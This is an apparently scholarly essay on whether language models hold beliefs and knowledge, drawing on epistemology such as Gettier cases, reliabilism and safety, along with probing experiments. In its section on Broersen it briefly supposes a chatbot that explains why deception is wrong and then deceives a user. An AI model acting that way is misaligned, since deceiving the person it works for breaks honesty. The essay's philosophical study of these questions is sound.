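| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
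| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was more likely playing a role than changing its mind during the conversation. When they gave it a script in which two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. People don't normally change their minds every time the other side speaks. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that became conscious.

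Role-play doesn't explain everything either, because an actor who plays a flat-earther still believes that the earth is round. The probe found no such stable belief about chakras in Gemma, though another probe might. The experiment used only a few conversations, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the direction they measured caused the model's answers.

The results are more encouraging for ordinary facts. The model's representation of these persisted through both conversations, so its representation of Ottawa as the capital of Canada would probably persist through a discussion of chakras too. It might not persist through a long conversation in which a chatbot's replies repeatedly gave Toronto as the capital.

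### Are a model's words meaningless?

Some philosophers deny that language models say anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that models lack these intentions.

They defend the first premise with examples. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat. Most of us would say that her statement was false, even though it would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat. So her intention must have helped determine what she said. They extend this to language in general, because a string of letters could mean anything and conventions differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and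 about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is using.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise by arguing that a model trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to, so it can't intend to refer to them. One common reply is that we can borrow meaning from other people. No one alive has met Aristotle, but we can refer to him by name because others did before us. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that we borrow meaning this way, but deny that deferring to others can replace a speaker's intentions.

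Goldstein and Levinstein give a different reply to worries about text-only training. They argue that text about cats exists because of cats, so a causal chain connects cats to a model's activations, although it is longer than in our own case. They add that many models now also take images as input, which gives them a more direct connection to the world.

The argument poses only a limited threat to the view that models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people who recite French without understanding it still have plenty of beliefs. Likewise, a model's activations could represent Ottawa as Canada's capital even if the word "Ottawa" meant nothing when the model produced it. We also can't use the argument to show that models have no beliefs unless we first establish that they lack the relevant mental states, which is much of what is in dispute. The argument does weaken the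 evidence from a model's output, because we couldn't take "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" at face value as an expression of what the model thinks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models write.

### Do models act on what they state?

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that chatbots don't base their behavior on the knowledge their answers display. A chatbot might explain correctly why it is wrong to deceive people and then deceive someone in the next message. People do this too, but Broersen thinks the problem is fundamental in chatbots because the core training method can't connect what a model states with how it behaves, so more data won't help. Broersen also blames this disconnect for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

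If this were right, models would fail the use standard and probably wouldn't count as believers on any of the three views. But the claim is very general, and some evidence counts against it. Slocum and colleagues trained models to accept a false baking temperature, and the models also used that temperature in code for an oven. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options and compared the reason each model gave with the one that best explained its choices. The choices were systematic and predictable, which suggests that the models were doing something more orderly than imitating reasons.

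Broersen could reply that a statement about ovens and a piece of code for ovens are two patterns learned from the same documents, and neither depends on the other. Researchers could test between these explanations by changing one internal state and seeing whether the statement and the behavior change together. If they regularly did, there would be little disconnect between the two, at least for that subject.

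### How much do failures count?

Many arguments that language models lack beliefs start from a failure, such as an answer that changes when someone rewords the question. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this the "robustness strategy" and compare it to a tutor's reasoning about a student. If the student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor will suspect that the student memorized the answers.

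They accept that this can be good reasoning, but only if no other explanation of the failure is equally good. Someone can have an ability and fail to show it. Models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters, so the failure comes more from the form of the input than from an inability to count. People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" although they know it was Noah, and we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

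This is a good reply to arguments based on occasional errors, such as GPT-5's on difficult paraphrases. It works less well when a model fails almost every time, as GPT-3 did with reversed facts about invented people, because the narrower explanation then fits both the successes and the failures.

Grzankowski and colleagues also consider attempts to explain away a model's apparent beliefs by describing how training produced its behavior, but don't find them decisive. They conclude that our habit of attributing beliefs and knowledge to chatbots gives us some reason to think chatbots have them, unless we find evidence to the contrary, because these states don't require very much. They recommend more caution about consciousness, which requires more. A dispositionalist can agree that belief doesn't require very much, but a representationalist will first want to know what is going on inside the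 model.

### Knowledge without belief

A few philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief. In 1966, Colin Radford described a man who sincerely insists that he knows no English history. When made to guess, he correctly says that Queen Elizabeth I died in 1603. He had once learned the date but forgotten that he had learned it. Radford thought that the man knew the date but didn't believe it, because he thought he was guessing. Others would say that he believed it without realizing, or that he didn't know it.

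If Radford is right, a model might know that Ottawa is the capital of Canada even if it has nothing stable enough to count as a belief about it. But his example is a person who believes many other things. It suggests that a person can know a particular fact without believing it, but it doesn't show that something with no beliefs at all could know anything.

For Broersen, believing something means committing yourself to its truth in the face of uncertainty, and it is hard to see how a model could do that. But philosophers developed the usual conditions on knowledge for humans, and Broersen thinks we should hesitate to apply them to AI. Broersen instead suggests a pragmatic notion of knowledge, on which a chatbot's answers are the knowledge it has. If the world had been different, the texts the chatbot was trained on would have been different, and so would its answers.

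On this notion, models clearly have a great deal of knowledge. But Broersen says we speak of texts as containing knowledge in the same way. An atlas therefore has it too, and we still can't say whether a model is more like the atlas or its reader. Radford's account is more demanding. The man in his example has to give the right date because he once learned it, so a model that guessed "Ottawa" by luck wouldn't know Canada's capital on his view either.

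## What turns true belief into knowledge, and do models have it?

Suppose a language model does believe that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Its belief is true, but on most accounts that isn't enough for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and is certain, for no reason, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but he didn't know it would. Philosophers have proposed several further conditions to separate knowledge from lucky guesses, and a single correct answer from a model can meet some of them and fail others.

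### Justification

The best-known proposal is that the belief must be justified. On this analysis, a person knows a proposition exactly when

1. the proposition is true,
2. she believes it, and
3. her belief is justified.

A belief is justified if it has the right kind of support, even if the person who holds it has never given an argument for it. Most people know that five plus five is ten, though they have never tried to justify that belief and wouldn't know how to start.

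To count as knowledge, a belief must also be based on the evidence that supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighborhood is dangerous and then comes to believe it because a black cat crosses the street. She has good reasons for her belief, but they aren't why she holds it. Similarly, when a chatbot answers a question and then lists good reasons for its answer, those reasons may have had nothing to do with how it produced the answer.

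Philosophers disagree about what the support consists of. Internalists think it depends only on the believer's internal states, such as her experiences and memories. Externalists think other things can matter too, such as how often her way of forming beliefs leads to the truth.

The easiest case for an internalist is a model with a source in its prompt. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how models respond to different kinds of evidence. Their confidence and accuracy were high when the evidence was correct and relevant. Both fell when the evidence was irrelevant, though an ideal reasoner would have ignored it, and the models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. So models respond to evidence, though not always as they should, and much the same is true of people.

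A model's evidence is harder to identify when the prompt contains no source. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) consider how ChatGPT could be justified in believing that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. They find it too simple to say that the model learned this by reading its training text, because a model doesn't understand English when training starts. Models also reject many claims in their training text and know things that the text never states.

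They suggest instead that a model's disposition to continue a text in a certain way is itself part of the model's evidence. They compare it to our sense of grammar. We can tell at once that "Uranium slither quickly and under proper sufficiency or" is not a sentence, usually without being able to say why. We treat this sense as evidence, though it comes only from long exposure to a language. Perhaps the dispositions a model gets from training on text are evidence in a similar way.

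The comparison has a weakness, because how people speak largely determines what is grammatical, but how people write doesn't determine what the capital of Mongolia is. Exposure to speech is therefore a very direct guide to grammar, while a disposition that comes from text is good evidence about Mongolia only if the writers were mostly right and the training preserved what they got right. So the model's justification depends on reliability, which is an externalist idea. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that models may have evidence only in an extended sense.

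### Gettier's two cases

Gettier (1963) argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge. He assumed that someone can be justified in believing something false, and that if they correctly deduce something else from a justified belief, they are justified in believing that too.

In the first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and although he doesn't realize it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

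In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. But Jones is driving a rental car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

We can build a similar case for a model. Suppose a user asks a chatbot where the swimmer Luca Bellandi was born. The model's training text mentions him only in lists of race results, but his surname activates a pattern that corresponds to Italians, and the model answers "Italy". Luca is a Canadian who has lived in Vancouver nearly all his life. He was born in Italy only because his mother went into labor early while on vacation there.

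This is a Gettier case only if the belief is also justified. Suppose 95% of the athletes with similar surnames in the training text were born in Italy, so the surname is good evidence. The model then gets from a reasonable but false premise, that Luca is Italian, to a true conclusion about his birthplace, as Smith did with the coins. If 95% isn't enough for justification, the answer is a lucky guess and fails the third condition instead. Either way, the model doesn't know where Luca was born.

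A second model might have learned Luca's birthplace from an interview with him. Both models answer "Italy", and a test like the one Petroni and colleagues used would count both as knowing the fact. To tell them apart, we could ask about swimmers with Italian surnames who were born elsewhere. We could also replace the internal pattern for Italians with one for Spaniards, much as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California. If the first model then answered "Spain" and the second still answered "Italy", that would be good evidence that only the second had learned anything about Luca's birth.

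One early response to Gettier was to add a fourth condition, that the person didn't infer the belief from anything false. This deals with the coins, and with Luca if we count a step inside a network as an inference. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives cases without a false step. In one, Henry drives through a county full of barn facades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes it's a barn. He sees it clearly, but most people who consider the case think he doesn't know it's a barn, because he would have believed the same thing in front of any of the fakes.

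A model could be in much the same position. It might have learned Luca's birthplace from the interview and recall it correctly, but make up a birthplace, just as fluently, for almost every other swimmer at his level. Henry has good eyesight and is only unlucky in where he is driving, whereas the model itself tends to make up birthplaces. If Henry doesn't know, it's hard to see why the model would.

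### Reliable processes

In 1979, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. His first version of this view, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs, even if the believer can't give reasons for it or examine her own mind. This version is still the most widely discussed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*.

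This suits models, because we can measure how often their answers are right. But it isn't obvious what we should measure. Between 68.4% and 98.9% of the claims in the encyclopedia articles in *LLMPEDIA* were true, depending on how many of the undecided ones were. On Faghih's short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right only 38.3% of the time. These were different models, but the gap probably also reflects that it's harder to answer someone else's question than to write about a topic you chose.

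Accuracy also isn't the same as reliability, because a model can decline to answer. Suppose two models each get 40 of 100 questions right. The first declines the other 60, while the second answers them all wrongly. A test that counts only correct answers gives both a score of 40%, but every answer from the first was true, while most of the second's were hallucinations. For a reliabilist, the relevant figure is

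reliability = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

which is 100% for the first model and 40% for the second.

### Per model, per topic or per question?

Any belief comes from many kinds of process at once, and these can differ in reliability. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that a reliabilist must say which kind matters. PhilPapers' *the generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes she is looking at a computer. Her belief came from visual perception, from visual perception under favorable conditions, and from visual perception under those conditions at that place and time.

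If we judge a model's reliability across all topics together, we get a single figure that depends mostly on which questions we ask. It would also be strange if a model's mistakes about obscure swimmers stopped it from knowing the capital of Canada. We don't judge people this way, since a geographer can know a lot about rivers and be bad at remembering birthdays.

Judging reliability one question at a time causes the opposite problem. A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. Its reliability on that prompt is therefore either 0% or 100%, and every correct answer counts as reliable, including "Italy" from the model that relied only on Luca's surname. The reliability condition would then rule out only answers that the truth condition already rules out.

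Judging a model topic by topic is better, but a topic such as "birthplaces of athletes" still mixes facts the model has learned thoroughly with ones it is guessing. A more natural approach is to group answers by how the network produces them. We can rarely do this for people, because we can't observe in enough detail how a belief forms in the brain, but researchers have begun to do it for models.

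Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer some questions and decline others. Features that lead it to decline are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model correctly answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declined to answer which sport an invented person called Michael Batkin plays. When the researchers switched on features for known answers, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

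So the network contains a signal that separates familiar entities from unfamiliar ones and affects whether the model answers. This helps a reliabilist, who could treat answers that come with a strong signal as the product of one process and the rest as the product of another. But a model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. Lindsey's team suggest that some hallucinations happen when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact it needs. That could easily happen with Luca, whose name appears in many lists of results. The model would recognize his name and, instead of declining to answer, rely on his surname.

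### Does a model know when it is right?

We can also group answers by the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence c, a share c are correct:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

If a calibrated model is 95% confident in each of 200 answers, about 190 of them should be right. As Freedman and Toni report, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. But Freedman and Toni found in earlier research that the degrees of belief models report don't satisfy the basic axioms of probability. A model would break one of these axioms if it reported being 70% sure that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and 40% sure that it isn't.

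The two findings are compatible, because estimates can be useful on average without being consistent with each other. A student might be good at telling which of her exam answers are likely to be wrong and still give inconsistent confidence percentages.

Good calibration makes a model more useful, since a user can ignore its uncertain answers, but it isn't enough for knowledge. A model that assigns a 50% probability to heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated without knowing how any of the tosses landed. Poor calibration doesn't rule out knowledge either. A nervous student who says she is only 60% sure of answers she always gets right is badly calibrated, but we might still say she knows them.

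### Tracking the truth

Reliability over a large group of answers may not tell us whether a particular one was lucky. Robert Nozick's 1981 account instead asks what the person would have believed if things had been different. A person S knows a proposition p if

1. p is true,
2. S believes that p,
3. if p were false, S would not believe that p, and
4. if p were true in slightly different circumstances, S would still believe it.

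Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. Careful versions also hold fixed the method by which S forms the belief.

Luca's case fails the third condition. If his mother had gone into labor a week later, he would have been born in Vancouver, but his surname would have been the same, so the model would still have answered "Italy". The model that learned from the interview does better, because in that case Luca would have told the interviewer he was born in Vancouver.

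The capital of Canada is a less straightforward case. If Queen Victoria had chosen Toronto in 1857, books and websites would now name Toronto, and so would any model trained on them. But if Canada moved its capital to Toronto tomorrow, a model's weights would stay the same, and it would keep answering "Ottawa" until someone retrained it or put the news in its prompt.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes these two kinds of connection to the facts. A model trained only on text can inherit the effects of corrections that people made before its training. To correct a new error, it needs a way for new facts to reach its output, such as a search engine, a sensor or a program that runs its code. Reynolds compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can measure the lead with a calibrated instrument and check the result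 against standards. A text-only model might produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. Both outputs could be true, but the laboratory is much more likely to detect an error.

Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick did and isn't proposing a condition on knowledge. In any case, it would be hasty to conclude that nothing with fixed weights can know anything. Someone who spends a month in the wilderness without a phone signal wouldn't hear if Canada moved its capital, but we still think she knows that Ottawa is the capital.

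 The lag matters more for facts that change often, such as which team is leading a league.

Cappelen and Dever consider a related worry, that a model's only evidence is testimony, which it can't check against anything else. They reply that further testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony, so having many kinds of evidence isn't essential. That seems right about training, when a model may process thousands of texts that mention Ottawa. After training, though, further testimony can reach the model only through its prompt.

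The fourth condition, adherence, requires that someone who believes a truth would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different. GPT-4.1 got some facts right in Faghih's test but would have given a different answer if the wording had changed slightly. Those answers may be sensitive, but they don't meet the adherence condition.

Nozick admitted that the sensitivity condition can't apply to necessary truths, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains. The angles of a flat triangle add up to 180° in every possible situation, so we can't ask what a model would believe if they didn't. The condition therefore doesn't help with mathematics, including the theorems that AI systems have recently proved.

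### A safety test with numbers

Many philosophers now prefer a condition called safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic idea is that someone knows a claim to be true only if they could not easily have believed it falsely, and the main defenders of this condition are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa.

Read literally, this condition would make even a blind guess safe when the fact is settled. For example, Ottawa could not easily have stopped being Canada's capital this morning, so the belief that it is the capital could not easily have been false, even if it was a guess. Pritchard's more careful formulation avoids this problem by requiring that the same method could not easily have led to a false belief about the same question, such as the belief that the capital is Toronto.

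Suppose we put the question to three imaginary models in 200 ordinary wordings.

| Model | "Ottawa" | Another city | No answer | Right when it answers | Right over all wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 196 | 1 | 3 | 99.5% | 98% |
| B | 120 | 70 | 10 | 63% | 60% |
| C | 60 | 0 | 140 | 100% | 30% |

Model A could hardly have answered wrongly, so its correct answers are safe. Model B is right more often than not, but its correct answers are not safe, because a small change in the wording could easily have led it to name another city. Model C never names the wrong city, so its answers are safe, but it fails to name the capital under most wordings and so does badly on Nozick's fourth condition. Whether C knows the capital depends on whether we accept the safety condition or Nozick's.

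These percentages weight all 200 wordings equally, but some are more likely to come up. GPT-5 sometimes failed on the paraphrases in Yu and colleagues' tests, but it took a specially trained model to find those wordings, so GPT-5 arguably could not *easily* have received them. Defenders of safety also don't give an exact threshold, so we can use the test to compare models but not to calculate where knowledge starts.

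Safety also depends on a chatbot's settings, so the same weights could produce safe answers in one product and unsafe answers in another. Suppose a model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 95%. If the chatbot picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will name another city in about one conversation in 20, even if the question is always worded the same way. If it always picks the most probable word, it will answer "Ottawa" every time.

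Safety also gives the right result for Luca. He could easily have been born in Vancouver, and the model would then have been wrong, even though the surname method is correct for 95% of similar swimmers.

### Competence and character

Virtue epistemologists look at the believer's abilities. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can be accurate (it hits the target), adroit (it shows skill) and apt (it hits the target *because* of the archer's skill). If a gust blows a good shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence.

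A model could meet this condition, since a competence doesn't have to be conscious or come with reasons. When a model has learned a fact from many texts and retrieves it in the normal way, its success seems to come from what it has learned. But the answer about Luca is true because of an early birth, not because of the model's skill at linking surnames with countries.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Sosa's distinction to cases in which a model acts correctly but explains its action incorrectly. The paper treats these successes as luck, so they wouldn't count as knowledge. But a wrong explanation alone doesn't show that the success was luck. People are often wrong about how they recognized a face, yet they didn't recognize it by luck. To show that a model succeeded by luck, we would need evidence about what produced the action, and the explanation may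 not provide it because it may have come from a separate process.

Linda Zagzebski's version is more demanding. She holds that knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, such as carefulness or open-mindedness, and that a virtue includes a motive as well as reliable success. A careful person, for example, checks her sources because she wants the truth. Zagzebski's virtues are closer to character traits than Aristotle's intellectual virtues, which include epistēmē itself.

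Developers can train a model to check its work and admit uncertainty, so it may behave much as a careful person does. Zagzebski's account also requires the model to care about getting things right, and a good record on factual questions doesn't show that it does. But the account may be too strict for people, too. Someone who turns on a kitchen light knows at once that it is on, without any noticeable effort or love of truth.

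### Knowledge without an analysis

After decades of counterexamples, some philosophers have given up on finding a list of conditions. The most influential is Williamson, who argued in 2000 that knowledge is a basic mental state, not a combination of belief and other conditions. He describes it as the most general factive mental state, which means roughly that anyone who sees, remembers or otherwise grasps that something is so thereby knows it. He uses knowledge to explain other notions, including evidence, which he takes to be everything a person knows.

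On this view, we can't show that a model knows something by checking truth, belief and justification separately. The earlier tests are still useful, though. Williamson also holds that knowledge has to be safe, so model B's answers wouldn't count as knowledge on his view either. To show that a model does know something, we would have to decide whether it has any factive mental states at all, and he gives no method for doing so.

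### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues turned five accounts of knowledge into definitions for language models.

| Their label | Main requirement |
| --- | --- |
| tb-knowledge | A true belief, with belief in everything that follows from it |
| j-knowledge | A justified true belief |
| g-knowledge | Knowledge as a basic state, based on Williamson |
| v-knowledge | A belief that comes from intellectual virtue |
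| p-knowledge | Success in prediction |

Their discussion is useful because NLP researchers rarely specify which sense of "knowledge" they mean in their papers. But two of its attributions are wrong. It credits the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to Nozick, who replaced justification with conditions about what a person would believe. Gettier cited Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer as philosophers who held something like this definition, and Plato as possibly an earlier one.

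It also describes Williamson's view as relativist. Williamson does deny that we can break knowledge down into parts, but he doesn't think that what someone knows depends on who is judging or on what a community accepts. He also holds that no one can know a falsehood. According to one published summary, a model has g-knowledge of a statement if it generates that statement, whether or not it is true. G-knowledge as described there may be worth studying, but it isn't knowledge in Williamson's sense.

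The first definition is too strict. A few axioms of arithmetic imply more theorems than anyone believes, so if knowing something required believing everything it implies, nobody would know the axioms. Gettier assumed something much weaker, that a person is justified in believing a consequence she has deduced and accepted.

Fierro and colleagues illustrated this definition by testing Llama 3 8B on statements about the platypus, but their example has another problem. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a generalization that allows exceptions, like "dogs have four legs". A zoologist can accept it and also accept that the platypus is a mammal and that it lays eggs. A model that accepts all three statements may just be treating the first as a generalization with exceptions. A fairer test would use statements without exceptions, such as "all mammals are vertebrates".

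The philosophers in the survey of 105 people were more skeptical than the computer scientists, but only 54% of them said that current models don't know anything, and 35% of each group took no side. The survey asked separately whether models could know things in theory, so respondents who answered "no" about current models may still have thought machine knowledge was possible. The sample was small, and the answers date from 2024, when models were much less capable.

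### From answering to knowing

Cappelen and Dever think that the whole approach of starting from a theory of knowledge is mistaken. They start from what we observe when we use a chatbot, and argue roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and reliably gives correct answers on many topics.
2. If something can be relied on to answer many different questions about a subject correctly, it knows things about that subject.
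3. Anything that knows things also believes them.
4. So ChatGPT has knowledge and beliefs.

They derive belief from knowledge, reversing the usual order, in which knowledge requires belief first. They treat answering correctly as strong evidence of knowledge, not as knowledge itself, and other evidence could in principle outweigh it.

They defend the second step by imagining Adam, who agrees that Claude has correctly answered "Madrid" but denies that it knows the capital of Spain. They point out that we infer knowledge from answers all the time. Teachers do it when they mark tests, and if a friend can tell us who directed *Pierrot le Fou*, we go back to her with other questions about French film. If Adam accepts this inference for people but not for Claude, he needs to give a reason. They also argue that if Claude doesn't know, its long run of correct answers looks like an unexplained fluke.

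The last point is too strong. A pocket calculator gives correct answers for reasons we understand completely, and few people would say that it knows arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a calculator doesn't understand questions, so it doesn't really answer them. But then much of the argument depends on the first step's claim that ChatGPT understands questions, and someone who doubts that models know things will probably doubt that claim too.

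Adam could also give a reason for treating people and models differently. When a student names the director of a film, we rely on extensive experience of how people learn and remember. For example, a student who can name a woman's son can usually name his mother. Berglund and colleagues' results with invented people show that relying on such experience can mislead us about models.

Cappelen and Dever also discuss hallucinations. When asked for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT 3.5 answered that Dave Yeates had walked across the seabed in 1975 in about five hours. When asked next whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it answered no. Cappelen and Dever argue that a wrong answer is still an answer, and that people are often just as bad. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs.

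This is a good reply to the claim that hallucinations show a model has no mind. It is less effective as a defense of the claim that models have knowledge, because most of the conditions above depend on how easily the believer could have been wrong. If a child makes up half of what she says about sharks, she has beliefs about sharks, but we would hesitate to say that she knows the half she didn't make up.

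Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, reach the opposite conclusion. They apply the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief and argue that models lack all three components. They say belief is a mental state that only beings with minds can have. A model's step-by-step reasoning describes how it reached an answer but doesn't give the rational grounds needed to justify a belief. Models are also designed for accurate prediction rather than truth, and have no direct grounding in reality. Krzanowski and Lipińska therefore consider it a category mistake to say that a model knows something, like asking what color a number is, and they propose a separate word for what models produce.

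Their point about reasoning is a fair warning, as Ingrid's case showed. The other two arguments are weaker. If only beings with minds can have beliefs, we still need to find out whether a model has a mind in the relevant sense. The argument about truth conflates whether a proposition is true with whether the speaker is trying to tell the truth. The truth condition concerns only the proposition, so "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" meets it whether a geographer or a parrot produces the sentence. The speaker's aim matters for some other conditions, such as Zagzebski's.

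Krzanowski and Lipińska also set aside the alternatives to justified true belief, and they acknowledge that reliabilism could allow that animals and machines have knowledge. A reliabilist could therefore accept much of what they say about how models work and still conclude that a model knows the capital of Canada.

If researchers found that a model had answered "Italy" only because of Luca Bellandi's surname, Cappelen and Dever could accept that it didn't know where he was born, since they treat correct answers as evidence that further facts can outweigh. But Krzanowski and Lipińska would say that the model didn't know even if researchers found that it had learned his birthplace from an interview and gave the same answer to every ordinary wording of the question.

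## Is there a weaker kind of knowledge that models have?

Cappelen and Dever think models know many things, while Krzanowski and Lipińska think models know nothing. Both pairs mean the kind of knowledge that people have. Other researchers suggest that models have a different or less demanding kind, so a model might know in one sense, but not in another, that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

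If someone asks you whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, you can picture both and see that the box would tip over. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, call this worldly knowledge, because you get it by using a world model. They use "world model" to mean an internal representation that preserves the structure of things in the world, including how they affect one another.

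They grant language models instrumental knowledge, which is knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. They mainly mean the ability to infer from a prompt what task it poses and predict the next word accordingly. For instance, "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") often comes before a summary, so a model has to learn that connection to predict text well. This ability goes beyond knowing the patterns of a language, but it might involve very little knowledge of the world. A model could translate by learning which phrases in one language go with which phrases in another, without representing what they are about.

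When Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 about the ball and the box ten times, it answered correctly every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the two phrases sounded, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. One pair of prompts given to a 2023 model is weak evidence, and this example is probably in the training text of newer models. But researchers can test the suggestion, because it implies that models should do worse as the wording becomes rarer and as the question demands a more precise simulation. Working out a liquid's exact path, for example, takes a much finer simulation than working out whether it will flow left or right.

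Yildirim and Paul allow that a model could have both kinds of knowledge. A model has too few weights to memorize all its training text, so training has to compress the text. One efficient way to compress descriptions of the world is to represent how the world works. They admit it takes a "leap of faith" to think models do this. They found the Othello experiment encouraging, but it used more than a million games, and each square of the board had its own token. Evidence from ordinary text was weaker. In one study, the distances between colors inside the models had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the differences people perceive. They concluded that models probably have partial worldly knowledge, mostly where the tasks in their training required it.

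The distinction is clearest for physics. It is harder to apply to a fact like Canada's capital, because nobody learns that by simulating anything. Most people learn it from a teacher or a book, and they also understand what capitals and governments are. If that understanding counts as a world model, we need to know how much of it a person must have, and whether a language model that can explain what a capital does has any less of it.

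### Would a thermostat count?

Instrumental knowledge depends only on a system's abilities, so very simple devices might have it too. A working thermostat's state reliably corresponds to the temperature of the room, and it turns on the heating when the room is cold. If a state that reliably leads to the right output is enough for knowledge, the thermostat knows that the room is cold.

One difference is range, since Yildirim and Paul expect a language model with instrumental knowledge to succeed at many kinds of task. Range comes in degrees, though, and on its own it is too weak a test of knowledge. A search engine that answers every question with the closest sentence in an encyclopedia covers more topics than any person, but few people would say it knows them.

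A better reason to exclude the thermostat is that its state has only one use. A language model can use the link between Canada and Ottawa to answer a question, correct a false sentence or plan a trip, depending on the prompt. But if instrumental knowledge requires a state that the system can use in many ways, that state is close to what dispositionalists already call belief, so instrumental knowledge looks less like a special kind of knowledge.

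Knowledge can be defined in terms of abilities and still be hard to get. For Piccinini and Hetherington, knowing that something is so is a kind of know-how, which includes representing the fact, grounding that representation in the fact itself and using it to guide action. A thermostat meets the grounding requirement better than a text-only model does, because the temperature acts directly on its sensor. But Piccinini and Hetherington have in mind the abilities of creatures with nervous systems, so their account doesn't automatically imply that thermostats have knowledge.

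### Can a system be flexible without a world model?

Yildirim and Paul think that a system could have instrumental knowledge with little or no worldly knowledge, as in their example of translation. In Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, we find a theorem that puts pressure on this idea. It concerns an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate the probability P that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

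√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0) at goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves those goals only half as often as a perfect agent would, the bound rises to about 0.14.

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, we could let a robot choose between a door opening on at most six of ten pushes and the door opening on at least seven. A competent robot has to choose the more likely outcome, so we can estimate how often the door opens by moving the cutoff until the robot's choice changes. Richens and colleagues also proved that we can't learn such probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, since its choices needn't contain that information.

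The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this assumption and extends the result to less general agents. But in both papers a "world model" is a set of probabilities about what follows each action, whereas Yildirim and Paul mean a representation of causal structure. A robot could encode how often the door opens without representing the hinge that makes it stick. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent consults it.

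Experiments on language models have had mixed results. *From Word to World* (2025) found that models could track a text-based environment over many steps if their training taught them how its states change, though this depended on the environment's complexity and how much of it the training covered. According to *World Models* (2026), models that predict future states in words accumulate errors over long sequences. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites evidence that models represent game boards and geographical coordinates, but also that they lose track of states and fail at multi-step causal reasoning.

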